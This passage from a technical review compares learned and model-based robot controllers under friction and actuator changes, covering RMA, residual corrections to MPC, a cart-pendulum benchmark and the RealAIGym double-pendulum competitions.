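RMA recovered most of the advantage of knowing the true values. A controller that estimated the physical parameters directly did worse than one that estimated nothing. Kumar and colleagues suggest that different parameters can have the same effect on the motion, as inertia and friction do in the coasting joint. RMA's eight numbers only have to differ between cases that call for different actions.

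The test put slow methods at a disadvantage because the simulator redrew the parameters with a probability of 1% at every step, or about once a second. The method in the last row used 40,000 samples, which is nearly seven minutes of walking. It would have had a better chance if the parameters had stayed fixed after a change.

The only friction among RMA's 17 quantities is friction with the ground. The robot's joint controllers subtract a torque proportional to joint speed, which is equivalent to viscous joint friction, and the simulator varied that coefficient from 0.4 to 0.8 during training. But the coefficient was not one of the 17 quantities, so the adaptation module was not trained to estimate it. An engineer who expects joint friction to change should add it to those quantities.

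### Worn and overheated motors

*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* applies the same idea to individual joints. A network called HealthNet uses the last 10 steps to estimate what fraction of its normal effect each motor still has. The policy receives these estimates and can shift work to healthier joints. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, the average return on flat ground was 14.9 for a policy trained on healthy joints, 16.9 for one trained with degraded joints but no health estimates, and 52.1 with HealthNet. The benefit was smaller for a robot arm picking up household objects, where the corresponding success rates were 40.6%, 42.0% and 46.5%.

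All of these results come from simulation, with a simple model of wear. For the walking robots, the model scales down how far each joint's target angle can move from a default pose. A joint with zero health therefore holds that pose, whereas a joint with a failed motor would go limp. The model also adds no friction, which would resist motion even when the motor is idle.

Another approach uses sensors that many servos already have. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, leave the policy unchanged and correct its commands before they reach the motors. Their network, TeAR, takes temperature, current and supply voltage as inputs, then scales and shifts each part of the command. When all readings are normal, TeAR does not alter the command. Unlike methods based on motion, it can detect a hot motor before the arm has moved.

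TeAR was trained on an assumed relation between the sensor readings and the loss of response. For temperature, the assumption was that a motor keeps its full response up to 43 °C and loses 95% of it by 75 °C. In simulations with other relations, the original policies succeeded in 25.6% of trials, and TeAR raised this to 31.8%. Dividing each command by the assumed loss gave 30.6%, so most of the benefit came from the sensor readings and the assumed curve, not from the neural network. The uncertainty intervals for TeAR's advantage over the original policies and over the division method both included zero.

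In another simulated test, TeAR raised the success rate by an average of 18.3 percentage points. A classical adaptive controller with access to the simulator's true response raised it by 15.5 points, while an RMA-style policy lowered it by 4.3 points. Domain randomisation made no difference on average, but this result may be unreliable because all its listed figures are identical to those for plain fine-tuning.

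On a real five-joint arm, TeAR raised the number of successful lifts out of 20 from 15 to 17 with a hot shoulder, and from 14 to 17 with the wrist hot as well. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The curve assumed for the effect of heat matters more than the size of the network. TeAR's training assumes that heat weakens the motors' response, so they need larger commands, whereas the gearboxes described earlier need smaller commands when hot because heat reduces their friction.

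### Further training on the changed plant

The review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) distinguishes methods that infer physical parameters, or a latent representation of them, from methods that change the policy itself. Moving horizon estimation (MHE) and rapid motor adaptation (RMA) belong to the first group. They respond within a fraction of a second because the slow modelling or training happens in advance, but they can represent only changes that the model or training included.

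With further training, a controller can in principle learn an effect that nobody anticipated, but this requires trial actions on the changed machine, which can cause falls. The cart-pendulum experiment in the next section compares further training with MHE.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments* (Anne, Wilkinson and Li, 2021) presents a faster version that updates a model instead of a policy. A neural network predicts the next state of a simulated quadruped, and MPC uses those predictions to plan 50 times a second. Training uses data from several conditions to find network weights that a few updates can adapt to any of them. At every control step, the program finds the training condition that best matches the recent data, then adjusts the weights to fit those data more closely.

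The robot using the adaptive model travelled 5.1 metres on average across normal walking, a stuck hip motor, slippery ground and external pushes. With a model trained only under normal conditions, the average was 2.6 metres. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of adapting online, because the adaptive model was also trained on more varied data.

### Leo: learning the friction that MPC leaves out

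The remaining methods combine a model-based controller with a learned part. Koryakovskiy and colleagues tested such a combination on Leo, a small two-legged robot whose gearboxes have Coulomb friction that depends on motor temperature and torque. They bolted its feet to a plate and had it squat between heights of 28 and 35 centimetres. The MPC model did not include joint friction.

The voltage sent to each motor was the sum of the MPC command and a learned correction. The researchers compared two ways to train the correction. One used almost the same cost as MPC. The other rewarded the learner for making the robot move as the frictionless model predicted:

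$$r_k = -\left\|x_{k+1}-\hat x_{k+1}\right\|^2.$$

Here $\hat x_{k+1}$ is the state the model predicts for the MPC command alone. This second method learned almost twice as fast in simulation, so they used it on the real robot. The learner also received the average temperature of the knee motors, which the MPC model did not include.

| Setting | Cost of rising | Cost of lowering | Squats in 15 seconds |
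|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation without friction, MPC alone | 0.52 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| Simulation with friction, MPC alone | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Simulation with friction, MPC and correction | 0.54 | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| Real robot, MPC alone | 2.20 | not reached | 0 |
| Real robot, MPC and correction | 0.79 | 0.44 | 3.3 |

On the real robot, all three training runs reached a steady squatting cycle within 7.25 hours. The correction added voltage in the direction of motion, as needed to offset Coulomb friction. Two runs took longer because the motors warmed above 40 °C and the learner had to explore how friction behaved at those temperatures.

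MPC produced the squatting motion and kept the robot from falling during learning. According to an earlier thesis that the paper cites, Leo could withstand only about five minutes of learning from scratch. The learned part compensated for friction, including how it varied with temperature. The combined motion was jerky. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest this was because friction dropped whenever a stuck joint broke free, so the joint moved too far and MPC pushed it back.

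A correction that makes a machine behave like its model may still not give the best control. In the stopping joint with tripled friction, a correction that matched the model perfectly would add $0.2v$ to the command to cancel the extra friction. The total command would then be $-0.338v$, while the best one is $-0.392v$. The correction reduces the loss from 3.9% to 0.6%, and the rest remains because the correction uses effort to cancel friction that helps the joint stop.

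The experiment shows that a learner can supply a missing friction term. Learning may not have been necessary, since the researchers did not test MPC with a fitted Coulomb term or with offset-free estimation.

### Corrections trained in simulation

More recent work trains the correction in simulation, where falls do no damage. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara, 2026) adds a learned correction to a fixed linear $H_2$ controller for a vehicle powertrain. The $H_2$ controller is optimised in advance for the nominal model, so unlike MPC it does not replan. Training varied the masses, three damping coefficients and the backlash by up to 50% either way.

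The table gives the average tracking error in simulation, with the standard deviation in brackets for the varied plants.

| Controller | Nominal plant | Random plants | Extreme plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based alone | 0.59 | 0.65 (0.50) | 1.67 (1.31) |
| Learned alone | 0.98 | 0.95 (0.34) | 1.48 (0.66) |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.70 (0.31) | 1.09 (0.41) |

The model-based controller performed best on average across random plants, but its results varied the most. The combination was clearly better at the extremes but worse than the model-based controller on the nominal plant, where there was nothing to correct.

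Yonezawa and colleagues also prove that the learned part cannot make the state grow without limit, because its output has a fixed maximum. The proof assumes that the model error also has a maximum. An error in damping grows with speed, so this assumption holds only while the machine stays within its normal operating region.

Computation is the main obstacle for full MPC, because every simulated robot must solve an optimisation problem at every step. In *Residual MPC*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) solved thousands of these problems in parallel on a graphics processor, 100 times per simulated second. Their learned policy adds torques to those from MPC on the MIT Humanoid, which weighs about 25 kilograms. The MPC model predicts the body's motion but omits joint friction.

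When Jeon and colleagues commanded a fast turning walk in simulation, MPC alone made the robot's legs collide, while MPC combined with learned torques kept it upright. The combination also crossed uneven ground where MPC alone failed because it mispredicted when the feet would land. MPC provided a workable gait from the start, so the learner needed less data and simpler rewards than one learning to walk from scratch. The learned torques generally opposed the MPC torques, especially just before a foot landed, so the correction did more than fix small errors.

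### Learning the cost inside MPC

A network can set the weights in the MPC cost function instead of adding to the command. Differentiable MPC makes this practical by calculating how the chosen action would change if each weight changed slightly, so training can pass gradients through the optimiser to the network.

*Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU* (Zhang, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a racing car. Training varied dry-tyre friction by about 10% either way and added puddles with a friction coefficient of 0.6 to the track. The MPC model kept its nominal friction throughout, and neither the network nor MPC received the true value.

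They then drove a full-size Lexus around an oval with a puddle at the entry or exit of a corner. The learned controller completed all four trials, with 12 passes through puddles. The same MPC with hand-tuned, fixed weights spun out in all four. Sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it travels, peaked at 4.2 degrees with the learned controller and at between 35 and 169 degrees in the hand-tuned trials.

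The learned weights on sideslip and turning rate were about 100 times larger than the hand-tuned ones, so the car was already avoiding slides before it reached the water. This made the controller robust without a friction estimate. MPC predicted the car's motion and limited its controls, while training provided a cost function suited to slippery ground. The hand-tuned weights were not similarly optimised for puddles, so the trials don't show how much a careful engineer could have gained by retuning them.

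## The cart-pendulum experiment with rising joint friction

Koryakovskiy and colleagues ran the most direct test of how friction affects reinforcement learning (RL) and model-predictive control (MPC). They gave both controllers the same simulated machine and nearly the same objective, then raised the friction in one joint and measured how much worse each performed. The experiment dates from 2017 and its learner did not use a deep neural network, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But researchers still cite its main finding, that RL outperforms MPC once the model is wrong enough.

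### Swinging up a pendulum on a cart

A 10-kilogram cart runs on a straight track, and a pendulum hangs from it, made of a 1-kilogram mass on a light half-metre rod. The controller has 5 seconds to swing the pendulum upright, balance it and bring the cart back to the middle of the track. It can push the cart with up to 150 newtons in either direction, and the cart must stay within 2.4 metres of the middle. The hinge has no motor, so the controller can move the pendulum only by moving the cart.

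The hinge has no friction in the nominal model, but the tests added viscous friction with a coefficient of up to 0.2 newton-metre-seconds per radian. If the cart stood still, a coefficient of 0.04 would shrink a small swing by about 11% each cycle, and 0.2 would shrink it by about 43%. The motor is strong enough to compensate for this damping. At full force it can exert a torque of about 7.5 newton-metres on the hanging pendulum through the cart, while gravity exerts at most 4.9.

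The cost per second is

$$L = s^2 + 0.5\,\phi^2 + 2\,\dot s^2 + 0.2\,\dot\phi^2 + 0.0005\,F^2,$$

where $s$ is the cart's distance from the middle, $\phi$ is the pendulum's angle from upright, and $F$ is the force on the cart. A dot marks a rate of change. The learner needed a discount factor, set at 0.99 per step of 0.05 seconds, so the researchers put the same factor into the MPC cost. A cost one second ahead then counts for 82% of its full value. This removed one of the usual reasons for the two methods to arrive at different control laws.

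### Remaining differences

MPC treated the ends of the track as constraints on its plan, while the learner received a penalty of 1,000 whenever the cart went past them.

The learner also received a shaping reward, an extra signal meant to guide it towards the target. This reward used absolute errors because squared errors become tiny near the target. A cart resting 6 centimetres from the middle adds only 0.0036 per second to the cost, compared with 4.9 for a pendulum hanging straight down. In a separate test, shaping lowered the learner's total cost by 0.6% and reduced the cart's average final error from 6.9 to 5.8 centimetres. Shaping therefore explains little of the difference between the controllers.

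An idealised version of MPC had a planning horizon of 5 seconds, and its commands took effect instantly, however long they took to compute. A real-time version had to produce each command in under 5 milliseconds, so the researchers shortened its horizon to 3 seconds.

The learner's policy and critic both used tile coding, which lays several overlapping grids over the possible states and stores an adjustable number in each cell. With 16 grids, the policy adds up 16 numbers, one from each grid, to get its command. The cells were much smaller near the upright position, where balancing requires precision.

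A cell not visited during training keeps its initial value, whereas a deep network extrapolates from the states in its training data. The two kinds of policy may therefore fail differently if friction pushes the pendulum into unfamiliar states. The benchmark's exact thresholds may not hold for current policies.

Training took 200,000 episodes of up to 5 seconds each, or almost 12 days of simulated time. Without friction, the learned policy moved the machine much as ideal MPC did. The coefficient of determination between the two, which is 100% for identical motions, was at least 90% for every state variable and for the force. Real-time MPC also got the pendulum upright, but the coefficient between its force and that of ideal MPC was only 48%.

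### Six controllers and their regret

Three of the six controllers were frozen: the learned policy, ideal MPC and real-time MPC. All three had been built for a hinge without friction.

The other three were adaptive versions of the same controllers. The policy got its 5% of extra training separately for each friction value, and both versions of MPC used MHE to estimate the friction coefficient during the test.

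The researchers measured regret, which is a controller's cost minus a baseline cost. For each friction value, they recomputed the baseline as the cost of the best plan an optimiser could find in advance, given the correct friction. *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025) recommends this kind of baseline because it reflects the real performance gap better than one computed only for the nominal plant. In the cart-pendulum test, leaving the pendulum hanging would give a regret of 11.73.

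Controllers with a random component had 50 runs at each friction value, and the graph shows their average regret. If a run ended early because the cart exceeded its position limit, the graph omits the corresponding value. The regret curves therefore need to be read alongside the friction values at which controllers began to fail.

### What happened as friction rose

All three frozen controllers degraded similarly. At low friction, ideal MPC had the lowest regret and real-time MPC the highest. At a friction coefficient of 0.09, RL had lower regret than ideal MPC. But RL first broke the cart's position limit at 0.12, ideal MPC at 0.18, and real-time MPC at 0.19.

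The adaptive controllers stayed within the limits over the whole range. Regret remained almost constant for both versions of MPC with MHE, which shows that the task was still feasible at the highest friction. The retrained policy did well at low friction but got worse as friction rose, and its results varied much more above 0.09.

The table shows how the result depends on which controllers are compared.

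| Comparison | Experience of the changed machine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen RL and frozen ideal MPC | None for either | RL has lower regret at 0.09 but fails at 0.12; MPC fails at 0.18 |
| Retrained RL and frozen ideal MPC | RL only | RL has lower regret above 0.04 |
| Frozen RL and ideal MPC with MHE | MPC only | MPC has lower regret throughout |
| Retrained RL and ideal MPC with MHE | Both | MPC has lower regret throughout, by roughly a factor of ten against retrained RL |
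| Retrained RL and real-time MPC with MHE | Both | RL has lower regret up to about 0.07, then MPC does |

Comparing the frozen controllers is the fairest test of robustness without adaptation, because neither had any information about the friction. There is no clear winner. RL has lower regret only over a narrow range of friction before its first failures, and a controller that is further from optimal on the nominal machine can happen to suit a changed machine better, as the short-horizon planner did in the stopping example.

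The failure thresholds are also hard to compare. If a single failure in 50 runs removed RL from the graph, its threshold of 0.12 reflects its least robust run. Frozen MPC has no random component, so its threshold comes from a single controller. If failed runs were instead dropped from the average, the graph understates RL's regret near the threshold.

### The break-even point

According to the abstract, MPC has the advantage if the uncertain parameters can be identified. Otherwise, RL performs better than MPC with an inaccurate model after a break-even point. This claim is based on a friction value of 0.04, at which the retrained policy overtakes frozen ideal MPC. At that value, the energy use of the machines with and without friction differed by 6.1%. The paper calls this measure ad hoc and does not state which machine used more energy.

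The retrained policy received an extra 5% of training at the exact friction value used in the test, which amounted to 10,000 episodes, or up to 14 hours of simulated practice. The frozen MPC controller still used a model with a frictionless hinge. The result shows that a learned policy with plenty of training on the changed machine can beat an MPC controller that has not been adapted to it, but not that learned policies tolerate unexpected friction better.

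In the reverse comparison, ideal MPC with MHE instead beats the frozen policy at every friction value, but that comparison is equally lopsided.

The original comparison can reasonably be defended because the learner, unlike MHE, could improve without anyone specifying which parameter to adjust, even if nobody suspected that the hinge friction had changed. Koryakovskiy and colleagues use the frozen MPC results to represent this structural case.

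But an engineer with 14 hours of data from the changed machine could also use it to improve the MPC model, although the benchmark includes no controller updated this way. If the model already contained a friction term, a short recording of the swinging pendulum would be enough to fit its coefficient in this simulation. Ideal MPC would then have the correct model, and its regret should be close to the small numerical error it showed without friction.

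MPC can learn to compensate for friction from data, even without a friction term in its model. *Data-Efficient Model Learning for Control with Jacobian-Regularized Dynamic-Mode Decomposition* (2022) fits a model to recorded motion, using the nominal model as a guide. The test task was to balance a pole on a cart with unmodelled Coulomb friction between the cart and the floor. MPC with the frictionless nominal model failed at friction coefficients above 0.1. With the fitted model, MPC succeeded at coefficients up to 0.3 using two recorded trajectories, and at 0.4 using three. A standard fitting method that did not use the nominal model in this way needed up to 19 trajectories and failed at 0.4.

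Balancing is easier than swinging up, and friction under a cart acts differently from friction in a hinge, so these numbers do not apply directly. They do show that the performance of frozen MPC is a poor indication of what a model-based controller can achieve with data from a changed machine.

### When both controllers adapt

The comparisons between retrained RL and MPC with MHE are more balanced, but the two methods still adapted under very different conditions. MHE was set up to estimate the parameter that changed and had at most the 5 seconds of the test to do so. The RL controller was given no information about what had changed, but it had thousands of attempts to adapt before the test.

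The regret figures also differ in whether they count mistakes made while adapting. Koryakovskiy (2018) explains in a footnote to *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the benchmark, that the retrained policy's regret covers only the run after training, so it excludes poor attempts during the 10,000 practice episodes. With MHE, regret includes any mistakes made while the estimate is still wrong.

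The researchers found that swing-up is very sensitive to how the movement begins, so those early mistakes matter. The pendulum starts at rest, where MHE cannot yet estimate the friction. This helps explain why MPC with MHE did worse than frozen MPC when there was little or no friction. In those cases, the frozen model was correct or nearly correct, while MHE could move its friction estimate away from the true value.

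Excluding practice is reasonable if a machine will run for months after one retraining session in simulation, but less so if the learner has to practise on the machine itself. Retraining a working policy should strain a robot less than learning from scratch, which Leo could barely withstand, but 14 hours is still a long time to practise with faulty joints.

The crossover at 0.07 between retrained RL and real-time MPC with MHE depends partly on the amount of retraining. The learner got 5% extra training, which Koryakovskiy and colleagues think was too little at high friction, where the policy may have had to unlearn its old strategy first. More training would probably extend the range in which RL performs better.

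Computing time also limited MPC. Ideal MPC with MHE had about a tenth as much regret as the real-time version, mainly because the real-time version had a shorter horizon. The researchers describe this as a limitation of their implementation and list faster solvers that could reduce it. A faster solver would therefore move the crossover in MPC's favour, and with unlimited computing speed there was no crossover.

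The experiment did not test policies trained on a range of friction values or MPC controllers with offset-free or robust designs. It changed only viscous friction, which rose from zero, so the results don't cover a hinge that sticks or one whose friction falls.

### Later tests with deep reinforcement learning

There appears to be no full repeat of the experiment with a deep network. Two later studies come close to different parts of it.

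In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) compared frozen controllers for a car that follows another at a set time gap. They trained a neural network with the deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm (DDPG), using the same simple vehicle model and cost function as MPC. When that model was correct, the learned policy's average cost was 5.8% above the optimum, and MPC was almost exactly optimal.

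When the model was badly wrong, the order reversed and the learned policy had the lower cost. With an unmodelled delay of up to 0.2 seconds, MPC and the learned policy had similar costs. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, MPC made the car oscillate and had a much higher cost. In a detailed simulation of a Toyota Prius following a car driven in standard patterns, MPC's cost was 7.5% to 52.2% higher than the learned policy's.

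This supports the idea that a frozen policy can overtake frozen MPC as model error grows. MPC seems to have lost because it reacted too sharply. On the highway pattern it kept the gap error smaller, but its largest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was almost five times that of the learned policy. An exact optimiser for the wrong model can be more aggressive than an approximate one. However, the study does not test friction, because another controller in the simulated car cancelled air drag and rolling resistance.

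Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) did include friction in *To Learn or Not to Learn*. They cite the break-even result without mentioning that the winning policy had extra training, and their own experiment has a similar imbalance. The task was to balance a pole on a cart, and the real track had Coulomb friction and small hills that the MPC model left out. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep RL algorithm, directly on that track, while MPC kept the nominal model.

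SAC had an average cost of 96.3, compared with 104.2 for MPC, and beat MPC in all five training runs. PPO, the other learning algorithm tested, diverged. SAC's 8% advantage is modest given that it was both trained and tuned on the real track used in the test, while MPC was tuned only on the nominal one.

The researchers did not test MPC with friction and hills in its model, but a separate simulation suggests that better information could have helped it considerably. They simulated random disturbances from a range wide enough to cover the effects of the track, and gave one MPC controller advance knowledge of them. Its control cost was on average 98% lower than that of nominal MPC. This is an upper limit on the improvement, because no estimator could predict random disturbances. It also does not apply directly to the real track, where the forces follow a regular pattern.

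In the four other cases that Schulte and colleagues tested, no learned policy had a lower cost than MPC in any of five training runs. One was a chemical reactor whose model had reaction rates that were wrong by 5% and 10%. The reactor changes slowly, so MPC had enough time to correct the errors through feedback. A wrong model is therefore not enough to give RL an advantage, even when the learner trains on the real plant.

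All of these comparisons took place in simulation. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) moved a deep RL policy for cart-pole swing-up to laboratory hardware without further training. The swing-up seemed to be working at first, but the policy switched the motor so abruptly between extremes that the cart slipped when it changed direction, and its plastic wheels broke. The researchers suspect that the cause was sensor noise, small errors in the model and the motor's physical limits, all of which were absent from training.

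## The double-pendulum competitions, 2023 to 2026

Few comparisons of learned policies and MPC have used real machines. One that has is AI Olympics with RealAIGym, a series of four competitions that the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Chalmers University of Technology have run since 2023. Reinforcement learning won the first two and MPC won the last two. However, the task, rules and entrants changed from year to year, and MPC and learned policies competed against each other on the real machine only in 2025, so the results do not show that MPC has overtaken learning.

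### One motor for two joints

The machine is a double pendulum, with an upper link that hangs from a shoulder joint and a lower link that hangs from an elbow joint. The controller has to swing both links upright and balance them there with a single motor. The machine is called an acrobot if the motor is in the elbow and a pendubot if it is in the shoulder. The motion is chaotic, so a small error in the model soon becomes a large error in the predicted position.

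In practice both joints contain a motor, but only one drives the arm. The other measures its joint's angle and adds friction. In *Open Source Dual-Purpose Acrobot and Pendubot Platform*, Wiebe, Kumar and Shala (2023) measured Coulomb friction of 0.093 newton-metres in the shoulder motor and 0.077 in the elbow motor. The viscous coefficients were only 0.001 newton-metre-seconds per radian.

DFKI's (2024) rules for the second competition let teams apply up to 0.5 newton-metres at the passive joint to cancel its friction, and the 2025 rules kept this limit. The limit is more than five times the measured Coulomb friction, so a team with a good friction estimate could cancel nearly all of the friction. The systematic test of changed friction took place in simulation, and the organisers did not deliberately change the friction of the real arm in any edition.

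### What the robustness score measures

The test changes ten physical parameters of the simulated arm one at a time, while the controller keeps the original values. Each parameter takes 21 values, which makes 210 runs. The ranges come from Wiebe, Kumar and Shala.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Viscous friction, each joint | −0.1 to 0.1 newton-metre-seconds per radian |
| Coulomb friction, each joint | −0.2 to 0.2 newton-metres |
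| Five terms for mass, centre of mass and inertia | 75% to 125% of the identified value |
| Motor inertia | 0 to 0.0001 kilogram-square-metres |

A negative friction value represents friction compensation that is too strong, which pushes the joint in the direction it is already moving. If the 21 values are evenly spaced, ten are negative, so nearly half of the friction runs test overcompensation. The largest Coulomb value is a little over twice the measured one. The largest viscous value is 100 times the measured one and would take a torque of 1 newton-metre to overcome at 10 radians per second.

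The percentage of successful swing-ups in these 210 runs is the model-error result. Since 2024, the overall robustness score has been the average of this result and five others, for noisy speed readings, noisy torque, imperfect motor response, delay and random pushes. The share of the score that depends on friction is therefore

$$\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{4}{10} \approx 0.067.$$

A controller could fail in every friction run and still score 0.93.

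The results also differ greatly between the two joints, which the average doesn't show. Wiebe, Kumar and Shala tested a form of MPC based on the iterative linear-quadratic regulator (iLQR), which improves a plan by repeatedly treating the arm's motion as linear near the current plan. Their controller replanned at every step to stay close to a trajectory computed in advance. The table gives its successes out of 21 on an arm with a longer upper link.

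| Changed parameter | Acrobot (elbow motor) | Pendubot (shoulder motor) |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder Coulomb friction | 1 | 21 |
| Elbow Coulomb friction | 14 | 6 |
| Shoulder viscous friction | 9 | 21 |
| Elbow viscous friction | 19 | 7 |

On both machines, friction in the passive joint impaired control much more than friction in the motorised joint. A motor can counter friction in its own joint directly, but it can affect the other joint only by moving the arm. An MPC controller that tolerates a given increase in friction on a fully motorised robot may therefore fail under the same increase when one joint has no motor.

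### HistorySAC and the stock baselines

*Velocity-History-Based Soft Actor-Critic* (Faust, Maraqten and colleagues, 2024) reports a wide gap between a learned policy and MPC on this test. The policy, HistorySAC, uses the SAC algorithm and receives the last 12 velocity measurements along with the current state, so it can infer something about the arm's parameters from its recent motion. The paper compares HistorySAC with DFKI's controllers on the simulated pendubot.

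| Controller | Success under model error | Overall robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 92% | 0.905 |
| Time-varying LQR | 62.9% | 0.76 |
| iLQR-based MPC | 31.9% | 0.665 |

Time-varying LQR also follows a trajectory computed in advance, but it does not replan. At time $t$ it applies

$$u(t) = u_d(t) - K(t)\left[x(t)-x_d(t)\right],$$

where $x_d$ and $u_d$ are the planned state and torque, and the gains $K(t)$ change over the course of the movement. This simpler controller succeeded about twice as often as MPC under model error, so replanning with the wrong parameters brought no advantage here.

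Faust and colleagues trained HistorySAC in a set of simulated environments, each with one kind of disturbance that varied in size between episodes. The other controllers were stock baselines supplied by DFKI. The parameter changes were therefore unmodelled only for the baselines. The test shows what a policy gains from varied training and a memory, but it gives little evidence about which kind of controller handles unmodelled changes better.

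Results for the baselines also vary widely between tests. In earlier tests by Wiebe, Kumar and Shala, on a pendubot with a 0.2-metre upper link and a 0.3-metre lower link, trajectory-following MPC succeeded in 170 of 210 runs, or 81%. That is 49 percentage points higher than in the HistorySAC comparison, where HistorySAC led MPC by 60 points.

The acrobot results differ even more. In the earlier tests, the same kind of MPC succeeded in 77% of runs, compared with 26% for time-varying LQR. On DFKI's later acrobot leaderboard, MPC had 6.7% and time-varying LQR had 48.1%. The two tests defined success differently, and the controllers' settings may have differed too. The 31.9% result comes from one particular setup and does not establish a limit on MPC's performance.

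Faust and colleagues name high friction in the second joint as the main challenge for HistorySAC. On the pendubot, this joint is the passive elbow. When its friction is high, the arm needs much more torque early in the swing-up, when the policy has no history to work from. By the time the policy can infer the friction from recent velocities, the best moment to apply that torque has passed.

Without the velocity history, SAC could not learn to swing the arm up in the varied environments. However, part of HistorySAC's overall score came from filtering the velocity measurements. The policy acts 50 times a second and the simulator supplies 500 measurements a second, so the researchers averaged ten velocity readings for each action. This brought success under velocity noise to 100%.

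Training for robustness lowered performance on the unchanged arm, where HistorySAC scored 0.634 and a version trained only on that arm scored 0.683. The competition's performance score is zero for a failed swing-up, and a successful one loses points for time, energy, torque, jerkiness and speed. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2026) reports a performance score of 0.68 and a robustness score of only 0.77 for HistorySAC on the pendubot, so DFKI's organisers may have tested something closer to the version trained only on the unchanged arm.

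### High scores in simulation, failures on the real arm

The first competition, held in 2023, had three learned entries and no MPC entries. Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Athletic Intelligence*, report that a SAC policy scored 0.82 for robustness on the simulated acrobot but never swung up the real one. The winner, MC-PILCO, scored only 0.595 in simulation. Its team then retrained it on the real arm, where it succeeded in all ten trials.

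MC-PILCO is a reinforcement learning method that fits a probabilistic model to recordings of the arm's motion. It uses the model to simulate many runs of the arm and adjusts the policy to improve average performance across them. It then runs the new policy on the real arm, adds the recording to its data and repeats the process.

Time-varying LQR, which the organisers ran as a baseline, also succeeded in all ten acrobot trials. DFKI lists average performance scores of 0.821 for this baseline and 0.817 for MC-PILCO. On the real pendubot, MC-PILCO succeeded ten times, the baseline eight times and SAC four times. A third learned entry, a deep Q-network that chose among nine torque levels, did not transfer to the real pendubot. The baseline, a conventional model-based controller, was therefore about as good as the best learned controller on the acrobot and second best on the pendubot.

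In 2024, all four finalists used reinforcement learning. Each trial lasted 10 seconds, during which the motors added short bursts of unexpected torque. On the acrobot, DFKI applied four bursts per trial, with peaks of 0.5 to 0.75 newton-metres, and tested every controller with the same ten sets of bursts. The table compares the acrobot results in simulation and on the real arm.

| Controller | Success under simulated model error | Simulated robustness score | Real successes out of 10 | Real performance score |
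|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 58.1% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.03 |
| AR-EAPO | 67.6% | 0.73 | 8 | 0.34 |
| EvolSAC | 64.8% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.00 |
| MC-PILCO | 9.0% | 0.24 | 10 | 0.36 |

MC-PILCO had the worst robustness score in simulation but won the trials on the real arm, where the controller with the best simulated score succeeded once. This reversal is mostly explained by the fact that MC-PILCO's two scores belong to different policies. For the simulated test, the team trained a policy only on data from the nominal arm, and it usually failed when a parameter changed. For the real trials, they trained another policy on 30 to 40 seconds of data from the real arm. Wiebe and colleagues point out that the real arm then stayed the same, so the learned model was much more accurate.

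MC-PILCO's ten successes therefore show that it can learn quickly from a real machine, but not that its policy would have kept working if the friction had later changed. The 9.0% in simulation suggests that it might have failed unless the team had collected new data and retrained it.

The MC-PILCO team also prepared for the bursts of torque by training with disturbances drawn from the known distribution. Faust and colleagues left torque disturbances out of HistorySAC's training because the disturbances made learning too hard. Some of the difference on hardware may come from this choice.

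HistorySAC used only about 15 seconds of data from the real arm. The team adjusted the simulator's physical parameters until its motion matched the recordings, then trained a policy on several of the best fits. This fitting corrects a wrong mass or friction coefficient, but it cannot add an effect for which the simulator has no equation. MC-PILCO's model can learn such an effect from the recorded motion.

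AR-EAPO is the important exception, because its team used neither real training data nor domain randomisation. The algorithm, a relative of PPO, rewards the policy for acting unpredictably as well as for completing the task. In simulation the pendulum kept falling and swinging up again instead of resting at the top, so the policy trained on a wide variety of states. Wiebe and colleagues credit this variety for the policy's robustness. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because they did not test a version without the bonus for unpredictability.

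EvolSAC's zero is harder to interpret because its developers could not attend the final, so nobody tuned the controller for the arm on site. They had trained a SAC policy and then improved it with an evolutionary search that directly optimised the competition's score. Their training included some domain randomisation, but this was not enough to get the real acrobot upright.

The simulated score was an imperfect forecast even for the three policies that came from simulation. Their overall scores were within 0.06 of each other, too close to rank them reliably. The model-error column did put AR-EAPO first among them, but each run in that column changes only one parameter, while a real arm can differ from its model in friction, mass, delay and motor response at the same time.

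Simulated and real results contradicted each other less on the pendubot. AR-EAPO had the highest simulated robustness score, 0.91, and succeeded in all ten real trials. MC-PILCO scored 0.61 in simulation and also succeeded in all ten. HistorySAC and EvolSAC had nearly equal simulated scores, 0.77 and 0.79, but HistorySAC succeeded in seven real trials and EvolSAC in two.

AR-EAPO won the pendubot track with an average performance score of 0.65, against 0.64 for MC-PILCO. It nearly won the acrobot track too. Its best run there scored 0.594, compared with 0.486 for MC-PILCO's best, but two failures pulled its average just below MC-PILCO's. Each controller had only ten trials, so a difference of two failures could easily be due to chance.

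### How the contest changed

The table sets out who competed on real hardware in each year and under what conditions.

| Year | Task | Information about the real arm | Finalists' methods | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One swing-up from hanging | Up to 20 hours of remote access | Three learned controllers | MC-PILCO |
| 2024 | One swing-up with bursts of torque | Identified parameters and 15 hours of access | Four learned controllers | MC-PILCO (acrobot), AR-EAPO (pendubot) |
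| 2025 | Repeated swing-ups from random states | Identified parameters and 15 hours of access | MPC and learned controllers | MPC (both) |
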